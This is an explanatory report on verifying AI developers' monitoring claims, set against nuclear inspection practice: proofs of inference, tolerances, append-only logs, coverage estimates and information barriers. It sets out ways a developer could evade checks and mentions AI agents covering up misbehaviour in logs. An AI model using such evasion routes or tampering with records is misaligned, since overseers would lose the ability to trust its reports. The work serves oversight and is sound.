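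*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method between proof and recomputation. The provider commits to every intermediate value in a run, then reveals the values along a few random paths through the model so the client can check the arithmetic. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof for a model with 7 billion parameters took 388 seconds. Every check reveals some of the model's weights and activations, which a developer of a private model would want to limit. Checking only a few paths can also miss a small change elsewhere.

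### Rounding and tolerances

An honest rerun often gives slightly different numbers. Computers round after each operation, so the order of the operations affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

*DiFR* explains that the order of arithmetic operations in a language model often depends on how many requests the server is handling at once, as well as on the chip and the software. The effect is usually tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then be completely different. The checker can avoid this divergence by feeding the recorded reply into the model token by token, instead of generating a new one, and comparing the numbers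 at each token.

The evaluator then needs a tolerance. One way to set it is to run the same inputs many times on different chips and with different numbers of simultaneous requests, measure how far the honest results differ, and allow slightly more than that. If the tolerance is too tight, honest developers will fail the check, but a loose one lets a dishonest developer change the result without being detected.

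*TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each operation in the model. A single tolerance for the final output would have to allow for the rounding that builds up over dozens of layers. If each step starts from the developer's recorded input, the checker only has to allow for that step's rounding, which leaves much less room to hide a deliberate change.

The evaluator in the invented case can also calculate how many flags the developer could hide within the tolerance. Suppose the probe's threshold is 0.8 and honest reruns change a transcript's score by up to 0.001. A developer could record a true score of 0.8005 as 0.7995 and still pass the check. The evaluator can count the unflagged transcripts with recorded scores between 0.799 and 0.8. If there are 12, the developer could have hidden at most 12 flags this way.

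Averages can reveal a smaller but systematic change. Rounding errors should be about as likely to raise a score as to lower it. If these errors have a standard deviation of 0.0005 per token and are independent of each other, their average over 10,000 tokens has a standard error of 0.000005. A developer that lowered every score by 0.0001 would stay well within the tolerance for each token, but the average would be off by 20 standard errors.

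Another option is to remove the differences. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that repeats its calculations bit for bit, so anyone can settle a dispute by checking whether two results are identical. Making every request repeatable can slow a service down, so *LLM-42* (2026) does it only for selected work, such as evaluations and audits. A developer that knows an audit is coming could do the same for the transcripts it plans to submit.

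### Checking the probe and its activations

Suppose the model in the invented case has 70 billion parameters and the probe reads 8,192 activations per token. The probe then needs about 8,000 multiplications and as many additions per token. The model needs about 70 billion of each, or roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. If the transcripts average 2,000 tokens, applying the probe to all 50,000 of them takes about as much arithmetic as running the model on 12 tokens.

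An evaluator with the probe and the recorded activations could recompute every score on a laptop. The activations would take up about 1.6 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive, but the developer would probably want to keep the drive on its premises.

This would confirm the developer's arithmetic, but not that the activations came from the right model and transcripts. To check that, someone has to run the model on the transcripts, or the developer has to prove that it did so.

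| Check | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Recompute all the probe's scores | A laptop |
| Rerun the model on 750 random transcripts | About 3.5 minutes on a GPU that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second |
| Rerun the model on all 50,000 | About 4 hours on the same GPU |
| Prove the model's work on all 50,000 | Roughly $3,400 |

The GPU times assume that the chip runs at full speed, so actual runs would take a few times longer. Checking a sample of 750 would probably expose a developer that had altered 200 of the transcripts. The last figure is based on Solberg's cost of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens and assumes that cost rises in proportion to model size.

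A large AI company could easily bear all of these costs. The proof could also include the probe at very little extra cost, because it already covers the activations that the probe reads. It would show that weights, a probe, a threshold and 50,000 transcripts with the committed hashes produce exactly 200 flags. The developer could run the planted cases through the same process to prove how sensitive the probe is. Later audits would take less work because, as *zkLLMPoT* (2026) points out, a developer can commit to the weights once and reuse that commitment.

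However, neither of the newest proof systems could do this job unchanged. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs like Sable's would leak a private model's weights, and this job would need 50,000, one per transcript. FlashProve protects the weights but handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, about half the length of these transcripts. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls the system "intermediate progress". For now, recomputing a sample is more practical, provided the developer and the evaluator can agree on a machine to do it.

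### MIRI's design for rival countries

Two rival governments might never agree on such a machine. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, published by MIRI in July 2026, describes a design for this situation. The design is meant for an AI treaty between countries such as the United States and China, and assumes that each side distrusts the other's chips.

The design relies on simple parts that both sides can inspect. An optical splitter, for instance, is little more than two glass fibres fused together, and it copies the light from one cable into two. The system would work as follows:

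1. Taps on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside copy all the traffic. Small devices without software hash it in batches.
2. Only the hashes leave the building. Both sides receive the same signal, and the owner recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to make sure the device isn't sending out anything else.
3. The owner keeps the traffic and a list of what each stretch of it contains, such as a reply to a user or a file download.
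4. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the owner feeds the matching traffic into isolated machines in the same building. There are at least three sets of these machines, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspector and one by a third party.
5. Each set checks the traffic against the hashes, reruns the model and looks for violations of the agreed rules. The machines release an answer only if all the sets agree.

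Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complicated for anyone to inspect fully. Cankaya proposes having a small trusted device give the fast chip the inputs but not the claimed output, so that a compromised chip can't simply return that output.

The different machines also have to get identical results. Cankaya argues that they can if the owner records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last, a single number, changes from moment to moment.

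The system doesn't have to catch every violation. A country that wants to cheat in secret has reason not to if

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

Checking even a small sample of requests can give a high chance of detecting violations. Cankaya considers replacing the isolated machines with zero-knowledge proofs and calculates what the proofs could do at zkLLM's 2024 speed. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs running a 13-billion-parameter model, 100 GPUs could produce proofs for about 11,000 requests a day, or one request in 1.6 million. If every proof succeeded, the inspector could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules.

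Only parts of the system exist.

| Part | What people have built | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial equipment that copies and records traffic; the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 such devices | A tested tap that two rivals can both rely on, with hashing built into simple hardware |
| A filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic | A version that runs on a programmable switch, from Rice University | A version hardwired into a simpler chip |
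| Exact reruns | Cankaya's program that reproduces a GPU's rounding for a 4-billion-parameter model | An efficient version for large models |
| Isolated evaluation machines | Related devices for nuclear inspections | The full arrangement with three sets of machines |

The complete design is a working draft, and Cankaya asks readers to find its mistakes. One unsolved problem is how to respond to a mismatch, which could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. If the inspector treats every fault as cheating, the treaty will soon collapse, but if faults are easy to excuse, a cheater can blame the equipment. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

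Most of this would be excessive for one evaluator visiting one company, but the evaluator in the invented case could check old transcripts against independent, dated hashes from the taps. The hashes would also help show whether conversations were missing. The evaluator could pick stretches of traffic that the developer had labelled as file downloads and have the isolated machines confirm that they weren't conversations.

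### The wrong question and the undeclared machine

South and colleagues acknowledge that a proven score is only as useful as the evaluation behind it. A proof or a rerun, like an attestation, would confirm the count of 200 flags even if the probe missed most lies or the developer had picked the threshold that gave the fewest flags.

Both methods also cover only the work that the developer declares. Cankaya's design includes some checks for hidden work on monitored machines. Inspectors could compare the amount of work a group of chips can do with the amount shown in the records. They could also fill the machines' memory with random data, which would leave no room for a secret model, and check that the data is still there. But inspectors can do this only in buildings they know about. If some staff in the invented case used a copy of the model on servers that the developer never listed, the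 evaluator could verify all 50,000 transcripts without receiving any hashes from those other conversations.

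## Seals, logs and continuous monitoring

Suppose the evaluator in the invented case tests the deception probe in June and returns in December. The June results still apply only if nobody has changed the probe, the model or the records in between. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, face a similar problem at the fuel stores and enrichment plants they visit, so they leave seals, cameras and sensors behind and check them remotely or on the next visit.

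### Seals and cameras at nuclear sites

A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but it doesn't stop them from opening it. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) reports more than 23,000 IAEA seals at nuclear facilities.

The most common IAEA seal is a metal cap with a number and unique markings on its inner surfaces. The IAEA records the markings before it issues the seal. At the next inspection, the inspector replaces the seal and takes the old one to headquarters, where staff compare its markings with the record. Inspectors can check a fibre-optic seal on site. Closing the seal cuts some of the cores in its cable at random, so light shining through the cable makes a unique pattern. The inspector photographs this pattern and compares it with a picture taken at installation.

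Electronic seals send pulses of light around a loop of fibre and record the date, time and length of every opening. The plant's staff may open these seals when they need to, and inspectors later compare the openings with the work the plant declared.

The IAEA also had more than 1,400 cameras in 2016. They take still pictures at intervals from one second to ten minutes or more, which saves battery power and makes reviewing easier. Long intervals are enough in a fuel store, where moving anything requires a crane. Cryptography lets inspectors check whether the pictures are authentic. For example, a camera can sign each picture with a secret key that never leaves the camera. Newer cameras have a mechanism that detects tampering with the part that holds the keys.

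Together, these devices give the IAEA what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that the material its inspectors measured is still where they left it. As long as the record has no gaps, inspectors don't have to measure everything again.

These measures depend on people examining the devices properly. Roger Johnston, who led teams at the Los Alamos and Argonne national laboratories that studied the weaknesses of seals, found that a seal's effectiveness depends on how well it is inspected. If inspectors examine half of the seals at a site and recognise 60% of the opened ones they examine, they have only a 30% chance of catching a single opened seal, even if its design is excellent.

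### How the IAEA lost track in Iran

Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran accepted more monitoring than ordinary nuclear safeguards require. In February 2021 it stopped honouring those commitments, but made a three-month arrangement with the IAEA under which the agency's equipment would keep recording and the agency would not receive the data for the time being. The two sides later extended the arrangement by a month. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), the extension ran out on 24 June without a reply from Iran about what would happen next. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring* says that, as a result, the agency could not tell whether Iran was still keeping to the arrangement.

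That same June, an incident damaged some of the agency's equipment at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Bloomberg (2021) reported that when inspectors saw the workshop's four cameras in September, one was in pieces, and its recording unit and storage medium were missing. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, wrote that the agency could not recover continuity of knowledge over what those cameras had recorded.

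The IAEA (2022) reported that Iran continued to let inspectors service the equipment every three months while the data stayed under seal in Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022) describes withholding the footage as a pressure tactic to restore the 2015 agreement. On 8 June 2022, Iran asked the agency to remove the equipment. The IAEA (2022) reported that within three days it had removed 27 cameras and two other monitoring systems. About 40 other cameras stayed in operation.

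The agency then lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made and how many it had, as well as its centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) says the agency will not be able to restore this knowledge. Iran still had the recordings from February 2021 to June 2022, but Grossi warned that the agency would have to check whether they were complete and accurate before using them (The Jewish Press, 2022).

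The agency kept track of Iran's enriched uranium for longer. It estimated that on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing nuclear sites, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, close to weapons grade. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) notes that inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The agency stopped inspecting when the attacks began and lost continuity of knowledge over the uranium at the bombed sites. It aims to check such uranium often enough to detect a diversion within a month. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that by November 2026, 17 months after the attacks began, the agency still hadn't been able to verify the stockpile.

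If Iran let the inspectors back in, they could weigh and measure any uranium they found, but they couldn't work out how many centrifuges a workshop made in 2022 by visiting it now. Similarly, an evaluator can hash the weights a developer is using in December but can't recover a conversation from June that nobody recorded.

Iran's control of the stored recordings also gave it something to bargain with. An evaluator can't prevent a developer from withholding transcripts, but can ask it to send a hash of each day's records to someone outside the company. If the developer released the transcripts a year later, the evaluator could at least check that they hadn't been changed since they were hashed.

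### Hashes in place of seals

In June, the evaluator in the invented case could record hashes of the weights, the probe, the threshold, and the program that feeds activations to the probe and counts the flags. In December, the evaluator would compute the hashes again and compare them. The hashes should also cover the program's settings, because some can matter as much as the probe. For example, a limit on transcript length could exclude most of the long jobs that agents do.

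A matching hash is weaker evidence than an intact seal in one respect. A broken metal seal is supposed to be impossible to restore, but a developer could raise the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 in July and lower it again in November, and the hashes would still match on both visits.

Checks at intervals, like the pictures from the IAEA's cameras, are also less effective for software, because replacing a file can take less than a second, while moving nuclear fuel takes a crane and much more time. Checks at random times help if the change happens repeatedly. If a developer uses the higher threshold for two hours a day, a single random check has a 1 in 12 chance of catching it, and one check a day for 30 days has a 93% chance of catching it at least once. But if the developer does so on only one day, that day's check has an 11 in 12 chance of missing it.

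A better method is to record every use, much as an electronic seal records every opening. Each time the probe scores a transcript, the software could log the score and the hashes of the transcript, weights, probe and settings. The evaluator could then see which threshold applied to each of the 50,000 transcripts. This works only if the log entries are accurate, which the evaluator could check by running the software in an enclave or recomputing a sample of the entries.

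Developers update their software often, so most changes in the hashes will be innocent. The developer can keep a list of its updates, and the evaluator can compare it with the log, as inspectors do with electronic seals. If an update changed only the threshold, the evaluator can recount the flags from the stored scores. If it changed the weights or the probe, the evaluator has to run the planted cases again, because the old sensitivity and specificity may no longer apply.

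### A log that can only grow

In an append-only log, the developer can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving a trace, whereas entries in an ordinary database are easy to edit. These logs usually use a Merkle tree, which also lets a developer commit to many records with a single hash.

With 50,000 transcripts, the first round of pairing leaves 25,000 hashes, the second leaves 12,500, and so on. After 16 rounds, only one hash, called the root, is left. It takes 16 rounds because 50,000 is between 2¹⁵ (32,768) and 2¹⁶ (65,536).

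Suppose an employee has kept a copy of a conversation, and the evaluator wants to know whether the log includes it.

1. The evaluator hashes the employee's copy.
2. The developer supplies the hash that was its partner in the first round, and the evaluator hashes the two together.
3. They repeat this for each later round, using at most 16 partner hashes in total.
4. The evaluator compares the result with the root that the developer handed over earlier.

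If the two match, the log contains exactly that conversation, since even a one-character difference in the employee's copy would produce a mismatch. The 16 hashes take up 512 bytes, and they reveal nothing about the other conversations if the developer added random characters to each transcript before hashing it. The developer would then supply this transcript's random characters along with the partner hashes.

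The evaluator also needs to check that the log has only grown. Take a log with four entries and the root R. If the developer adds four more entries, which have a root S of their own, the root of the whole log becomes

new root = hash(R, S)

The developer sends S and the new root. The evaluator, who kept R from the last visit, computes hash(R, S) and checks that it equals the new root. If anyone had altered one of the first four entries, the two would not match. The calculation is more complicated when a log grows from 50,000 entries to 60,000, but the developer still needs to send fewer than 20 hashes.

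The log can't reveal tampering if only the developer has the old roots, because the developer could edit a transcript and rebuild the whole tree. It could also keep two logs and show different ones to different evaluators. Evaluators can guard against both by storing the roots themselves and comparing them with one another. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to help expose certificates issued without the website owner's permission.

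The log protects a transcript only after the developer hands over a root that covers it. A developer that sends one root each midnight has up to a day to edit a conversation before it is protected. Sending roots hourly would shorten that to an hour with almost no extra work.

### Conversations that never reached the log

A log doesn't show records that were never entered. If the developer's software skips a conversation before hashing it, the remaining 50,000 transcripts will still pass every check in the last section. The IAEA's seals and cameras have the same limitation, since they cover only the places where inspectors have put them. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but bombing began before they could. Five months later, the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained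 nuclear material.

Evaluators therefore need to estimate coverage, the share of relevant activity that the log records:

coverage = conversations in the log / all conversations

Coverage is the share of all transcripts that appear in the developer's log. The log gives the number recorded, but the total has to come from another source, such as records of computing use. Suppose the evaluator times a known batch of work and finds that 500 typical transcripts take one hour on one GPU. The 50,000 logged transcripts should then have taken about 100 GPU-hours. If billing records show that the staff's model used 140, coverage is about 71%. This is a rough estimate. If the time per transcript could be 20% higher or lower, coverage could be from 57% to 86%, and some of the extra hours may come from idle chips or failed jobs.

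An estimate this rough could show that a whole department's conversations are missing, but not that someone left out 200 awkward ones. Electricity use gives an even rougher estimate. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) think inspectors could convert a data centre's energy use into an approximate amount of computation, but this may reveal only large violations. They compare this to economists' use of energy consumption to question China's reported growth.

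| Independent count | What it could reveal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Computing use | A lot of model use with no transcripts | The developer may keep the billing records itself |
| Electricity | A building that does far more computing than the developer declared | It combines staff conversations with training and customers' requests |
| Network traffic | More messages to the model than the log contains | Taps on outside cables miss agents that work entirely within the data centre |
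| Employees' own copies | Particular conversations that are missing | Nobody keeps a copy of what an unattended agent does |

Sampling individual conversations gives a more precise answer. If the evaluator picks 300 conversations at random from an independent source and finds 285 of them in the log, coverage is about 95%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. But this estimate applies only to conversations in that source. If the source is employees' laptops, for example, the estimate would still be 95% even if the log left out every agent that runs overnight.

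In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) say that estimating monitoring coverage was a main focus of their three weeks at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research. They estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from GPT-5.5 and models that match or exceed it was eligible for monitoring, though the true figure could well be higher or lower, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). "Eligible" means that OpenAI intended the traffic to reach a monitor, so the share a monitor actually examined could be lower because of errors. The estimate also excludes an internal service whose traffic METR could not measure, and describes the system as it was in July, before OpenAI expanded it.

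A range that wide would matter in the invented case. If the 50,000 transcripts were 94% of all conversations, about 3,200 would be missing, and if they were 75%, about 16,700 would be. If the probe would have flagged 4% of the missing conversations, ten times the reported rate, the overall rate would be 0.6% at 94% coverage and 1.3% at 75%. The missing conversations quite likely differ from the recorded ones, because software rarely skips conversations at random and tends to miss a particular tool, team or type of job.

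### Protecting the recording tools

The software that records transcripts needs protection from the model as well as from people, because records are of little use against a hostile agent that can interfere with them. David Rein of METR argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026) that companies should treat the systems that record and display what AI models do as "security-critical infrastructure". Recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning, and Rein thinks current models are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers.

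This precaution seems sensible, and it is easier to take now than after a model has learned to hide what it has done. In the hypothetical case, the model's account should not have permission to write to the log or change the probe's settings, and a separate team should run the recording software. The roots stored outside the company would also help, because a model that altered an old log entry could not alter the evaluator's copy of the root.

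Rein points out that evaluators usually read transcripts in a viewer, which may shorten them, hide some parts or show certain characters incorrectly. For a few transcripts, the evaluator should therefore open the raw file, check its hash against the log and compare the text with what the viewer shows.

### Privacy and cost

Continuous monitoring can be expensive. The IAEA estimated in 2025 that monitoring Iran's commitments beyond ordinary safeguards cost €10.4 million a year, almost half of it from outside the agency's regular budget. The agency reported that its staff spent 14,302 days in the field worldwide in 2023.

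A log costs little to store. The hashes of 50,000 transcripts take up 1.6 megabytes, and the text perhaps 400 megabytes. Most of the expense is paying people to read what the monitor flags. If staff have 50,000 conversations a month, the monitor flags 200 of them, and each flag takes five minutes to review, the work takes about 17 hours a month. A million conversations at the same flag rate would take 333 hours, or about two full-time employees. A developer could save money by raising the threshold for flagging, so the evaluator should check whether a drop in flags followed a cut in the number of reviewers.

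Privacy is a stronger objection. Conversations between staff and a model may include medical questions, complaints about colleagues and plans for unreleased products. Employees who know that outsiders read everything may switch to a tool that isn't monitored, which would reduce coverage. Companies also have to worry about where the data might end up. According to Liechtenstein, Iran raised a similar concern with the IAEA after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Even strong supporters of monitoring accept this risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving inspectors ongoing physical access to AI chips, and lists leaks of sensitive information and costs to industry among the downsides.

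An evaluator can monitor the log continuously without constantly reading the conversations. The developer can send only roots and counts each day, and the evaluator can open a small random sample of transcripts during visits. If an employee asks the company to delete a conversation, it can erase the text and leave the hash. The evaluator could still see that the entry existed and count how many entries had lost their text. A few deletions spread over the year would be unremarkable, but 300 from one project in the week before a visit would need an explanation.

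Some developers may be willing to share the totals that evaluators need to estimate coverage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators monitor figures like these. If the evaluators could also see how much computing power each internal model used, they could compare that with the number of logged conversations without reading the conversations.

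Daily roots would also make an interruption obvious. If no root arrived on Tuesday, the evaluator would know by Wednesday that the record might have a gap, while the developer's staff could still remember what happened. The agreement with the developer should let the evaluator report such a gap publicly, even if the developer never explains it.

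## How weapons inspectors use equipment the host controls

IAEA inspectors at a fuel store can measure the uranium themselves. An inspector who wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead can't do this, because detailed measurements would reveal how the weapon works. The host may not be free to share those measurements, since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids countries with nuclear weapons to help others build them.

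Each side also distrusts any device the other has held alone. The host fears the inspector has hidden a transmitter in it, and the inspector fears the host has altered it to always give a passing result. Past treaties between the United States and Russia mostly avoided the problem by limiting missiles and bombers instead of warheads. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* attributes this partly to how hard it is to verify that a country has dismantled its warheads without leaking their design.

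### Inside an information barrier

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a permitted answer, such as pass or fail. The United States, Russia and the IAEA designed one together in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. They wanted the agency to be able to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe a design that works roughly as follows:

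1. The host places the sealed container in a shielded chamber.
2. One detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming from the container, and another counts neutrons.
3. A simple computer calculates the mass of the plutonium and the ratio of two of its isotopes, plutonium-240 and plutonium-239. The computer has no hard drive, and nobody can rewrite its program.
4. The computer compares the results with agreed limits. It checks whether plutonium is present, whether the ratio is below 0.1, as in weapons-grade plutonium, and whether the mass is above a threshold.
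5. A one-way connection carries only the yes-or-no answers to a panel of lights outside.
6. If anyone opens the system during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power, which erases the data.

The system also has an open mode, in which the inspector can measure plutonium that isn't secret and see all the data. The detectors and computers receive no signal about which mode is in use, so they should work the same way in both.

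Russian engineers built a complete system of this kind, called AVNG, at the Sarov weapons laboratory. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes how they showed it to American observers over three days in June 2009. The observers weren't allowed into the secure area, so each afternoon they watched video of that morning's measurements in a conference room elsewhere on the site.

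They checked that the video was genuine in several ways. They gave the Russians objects nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in that day's recording. They telephoned at particular moments to ask the operators to smile and wave. They also chose which plutonium source the operators would measure next.

The sources had certified contents, so the observers knew which lights to expect.

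| Source | Plutonium present? | Ratio below 0.1? | More than 2 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Yes | No | No |

The system answered correctly for all of them, and for a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. It also shut down properly when the operators opened a door or cut the power. For one test, they filled in the groove that marked a container's contents as unclassified, so that the system treated a known source as secret.

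The baggage tag and the phone calls were good evidence that the video was real, but they couldn't show what was inside the computer, which the Russians had built and kept. An AI evaluator who watches a developer's engineer run a probe is in a similar position.

### Why authentication stayed unsolved

Authentication, or making sure that an instrument is genuine, was the hardest part of the Trilateral Initiative. Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the initiative, wrote in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) that the host country had to manufacture every instrument used on its territory and certify that it leaked no secrets. This ruled out the agency's normal ways of authenticating equipment.

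According to *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021), if the IAEA had supplied the equipment instead, the host would have examined it by undisclosed methods, and the agency would then have had to make sure that the host hadn't tampered with it. If the host rejected a device, it might not have explained why or even returned it. The IAEA, the United States and Russia agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the two governments declared the project complete in 2002, before anyone had put the equipment into use. Mayhew thinks the parties could probably have settled the technical disputes with more time, and that the project failed mainly because of a loss of political will.

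Secrecy also made the equipment hard to repair. Two American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the engineers couldn't see diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues report that finding the causes took a lot of time. They suggested showing error codes to the host on a private display, with a one-way connection so that the host couldn't use it to tamper with the system. A developer that lets an evaluator see only "pass" or "fail" from its deception probe should expect similar trouble finding faults, because neither result would show, for example, that the software had failed to read a fifth of the transcripts.

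In 2007, Britain and Norway began jointly designing a portable information barrier made from ordinary electronic parts, and each country built its own prototype. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes an exercise in which they used both prototypes to follow the dismantling of an imaginary bomb. Norway played the nuclear power and Britain played the inspector, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium.

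The host supplied all the equipment for the secure area, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. Nobody authenticated the equipment during the exercise. Even so, the inspectors reported high confidence that they had followed the right object throughout, and they called the host's cooperation exemplary.

A second exercise in 2010, this time with Norway inspecting a British site, went much worse. The hosts had instructions to put security first and not to volunteer help. They wouldn't explain how the containers were made, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether the seals or the detector would work on them. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the inspectors left without a complete understanding of the building or a suitable plan for inspecting it.

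The difference between the two exercises suggests that a friendly host can make inspectors feel more certain than their evidence justifies. The 2015 report distinguishes trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence in one's own ability to detect cheating. An AI evaluator who spends a pleasant month at a company may gain a lot of trust in the company but little confidence in their own ability to detect cheating.

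In 2012 the team tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, then changed its software to make the results more accurate. They wrote the program in both a high-level language and assembly code to find out which version was easier to authenticate. High-level code is easier for people to read, but a compiler must translate it for the machine, while assembly code is much closer to what the processor executes. The team still called the result a research tool and said it would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

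### Attribute tests and template tests

The Trilateral and UK-Norway devices carried out attribute tests, which check whether an object has declared properties. These tests are simple, and the device doesn't have to store secret data about a real weapon. But a host could pass with a lump of weapons-grade plutonium of the right size that had never been part of a warhead. After the 2009 exercise, Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledged that none of their measures could confirm that the object was the declared weapon. They called this the initialization problem.

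A template test compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* divides the fakes that such a test must catch into those in which the host replaces some of the material and those in which it keeps the material but changes its shape or structure. A mass threshold can easily miss both. However, a template test works only if the reference is genuine, and the measurements of the reference are secret. One proposal is to take the reference at random from a missile base, because a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes just because an inspector might pick one.

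An AI evaluator faces a similar choice. Checking that a model scores above 80% on a benchmark is an attribute test, and many different models could pass it. Comparing the model's replies with those of a trusted copy is a template test, and for a private model the developer usually supplies that copy.

### Taking some copies apart

Joint random selection can settle the dispute over who inspects a device last. The host presents several identical copies, and the inspector picks some to use and others to take apart.

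In the version MacArthur and colleagues proposed in 2012, the two sides design the device together and the host certifies several copies. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and takes at least one other copy home, where there is time to examine every part. The remaining copies stay under joint seal as spares. The host never has to let the inspector open the copy that measures the warhead.

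Suppose the host presents ten copies, and the inspector uses one and takes apart three others. If the host has altered only one copy, there is a 10% chance that the inspector uses it and a 30% chance that the inspector finds it. The host's best plan is to alter two, which gives a 13% chance that the inspector uses one without finding the other and a 53% chance that the inspector finds at least one. These figures assume that the inspector always recognises an altered copy after taking it apart.

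The method also works only if nobody changes the copies after the selection. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* (MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, 2010) says that random selection changes the authentication problem instead of solving it. The inspector gains time and access but has to keep track of both the device at the host's site and the copy in transit. Small modules are easier to take home than a large machine, but harder to keep track of.

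### A measurement that records no secret

An information barrier measures secret information about a warhead and then has to hide it from the inspectors. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue that this makes inspection systems complex and hard to authenticate. They propose a template test in which the detectors never hold the secret information.

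The inspector aims a beam of neutrons through a warhead at an array of detectors. Suppose detector *i* would record rᵢ neutrons behind the reference warhead. Before the test, the host secretly exposes that detector to neutrons until it already holds N − rᵢ counts, where N is an agreed number such as 5,000. If the object under test then lets through tᵢ neutrons, the detector ends with

final count = (N − rᵢ) + tᵢ

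If the two objects are identical, tᵢ equals rᵢ on average and every detector ends with a count of about N. The inspector sees a flat image that looks the same whatever the warhead's design. Individual counts vary by about √5,000, or 71, but the size of this variation also depends only on N. If the host has removed some material, more neutrons get through and the image shows a bright patch.

A host with a fake warhead could prepare the detectors to match the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares at least two sets, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference and which behind the test object. If the host has prepared one set to match each object, the inspector has a 50% chance of catching it in each round. After five rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection is 1/2⁵, or about 3%. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence after five rounds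 at 95%.

The detectors can be bubble detectors, in which neutrons produce visible bubbles in a gel. They need no electronics, which are one of the easiest places to hide tampering. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) used simulations to show that the method could detect missing material while revealing nothing about the warhead's design. The method still needs a genuine reference warhead, so the initialization problem remains.

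Other researchers have tried to make the electronics simple enough to trust. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes an inspection device built around the 6502, a 1975 processor with only about 4,200 transistors. The processor's designers had no idea that anyone would use it to inspect warheads, so they are very unlikely to have hidden a switch in it to interfere with inspections. Kütt and Glaser write that almost thirty years of earlier research had not produced a viable and widely accepted inspection system.

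Warhead inspection still happens mostly in research and exercises. The United States, Britain, Norway and Sweden have worked on it together since 2015, according to Hiroshima for Peace. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a workshop in which participants practised balancing confidence in verification against the risk of exposing secrets.

### Open Skies

Inspections have worked under several treaties even though the inspected country supplied the instrument or the data. The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and take photographs. The country being photographed can insist that the visitors use its own aircraft and cameras.

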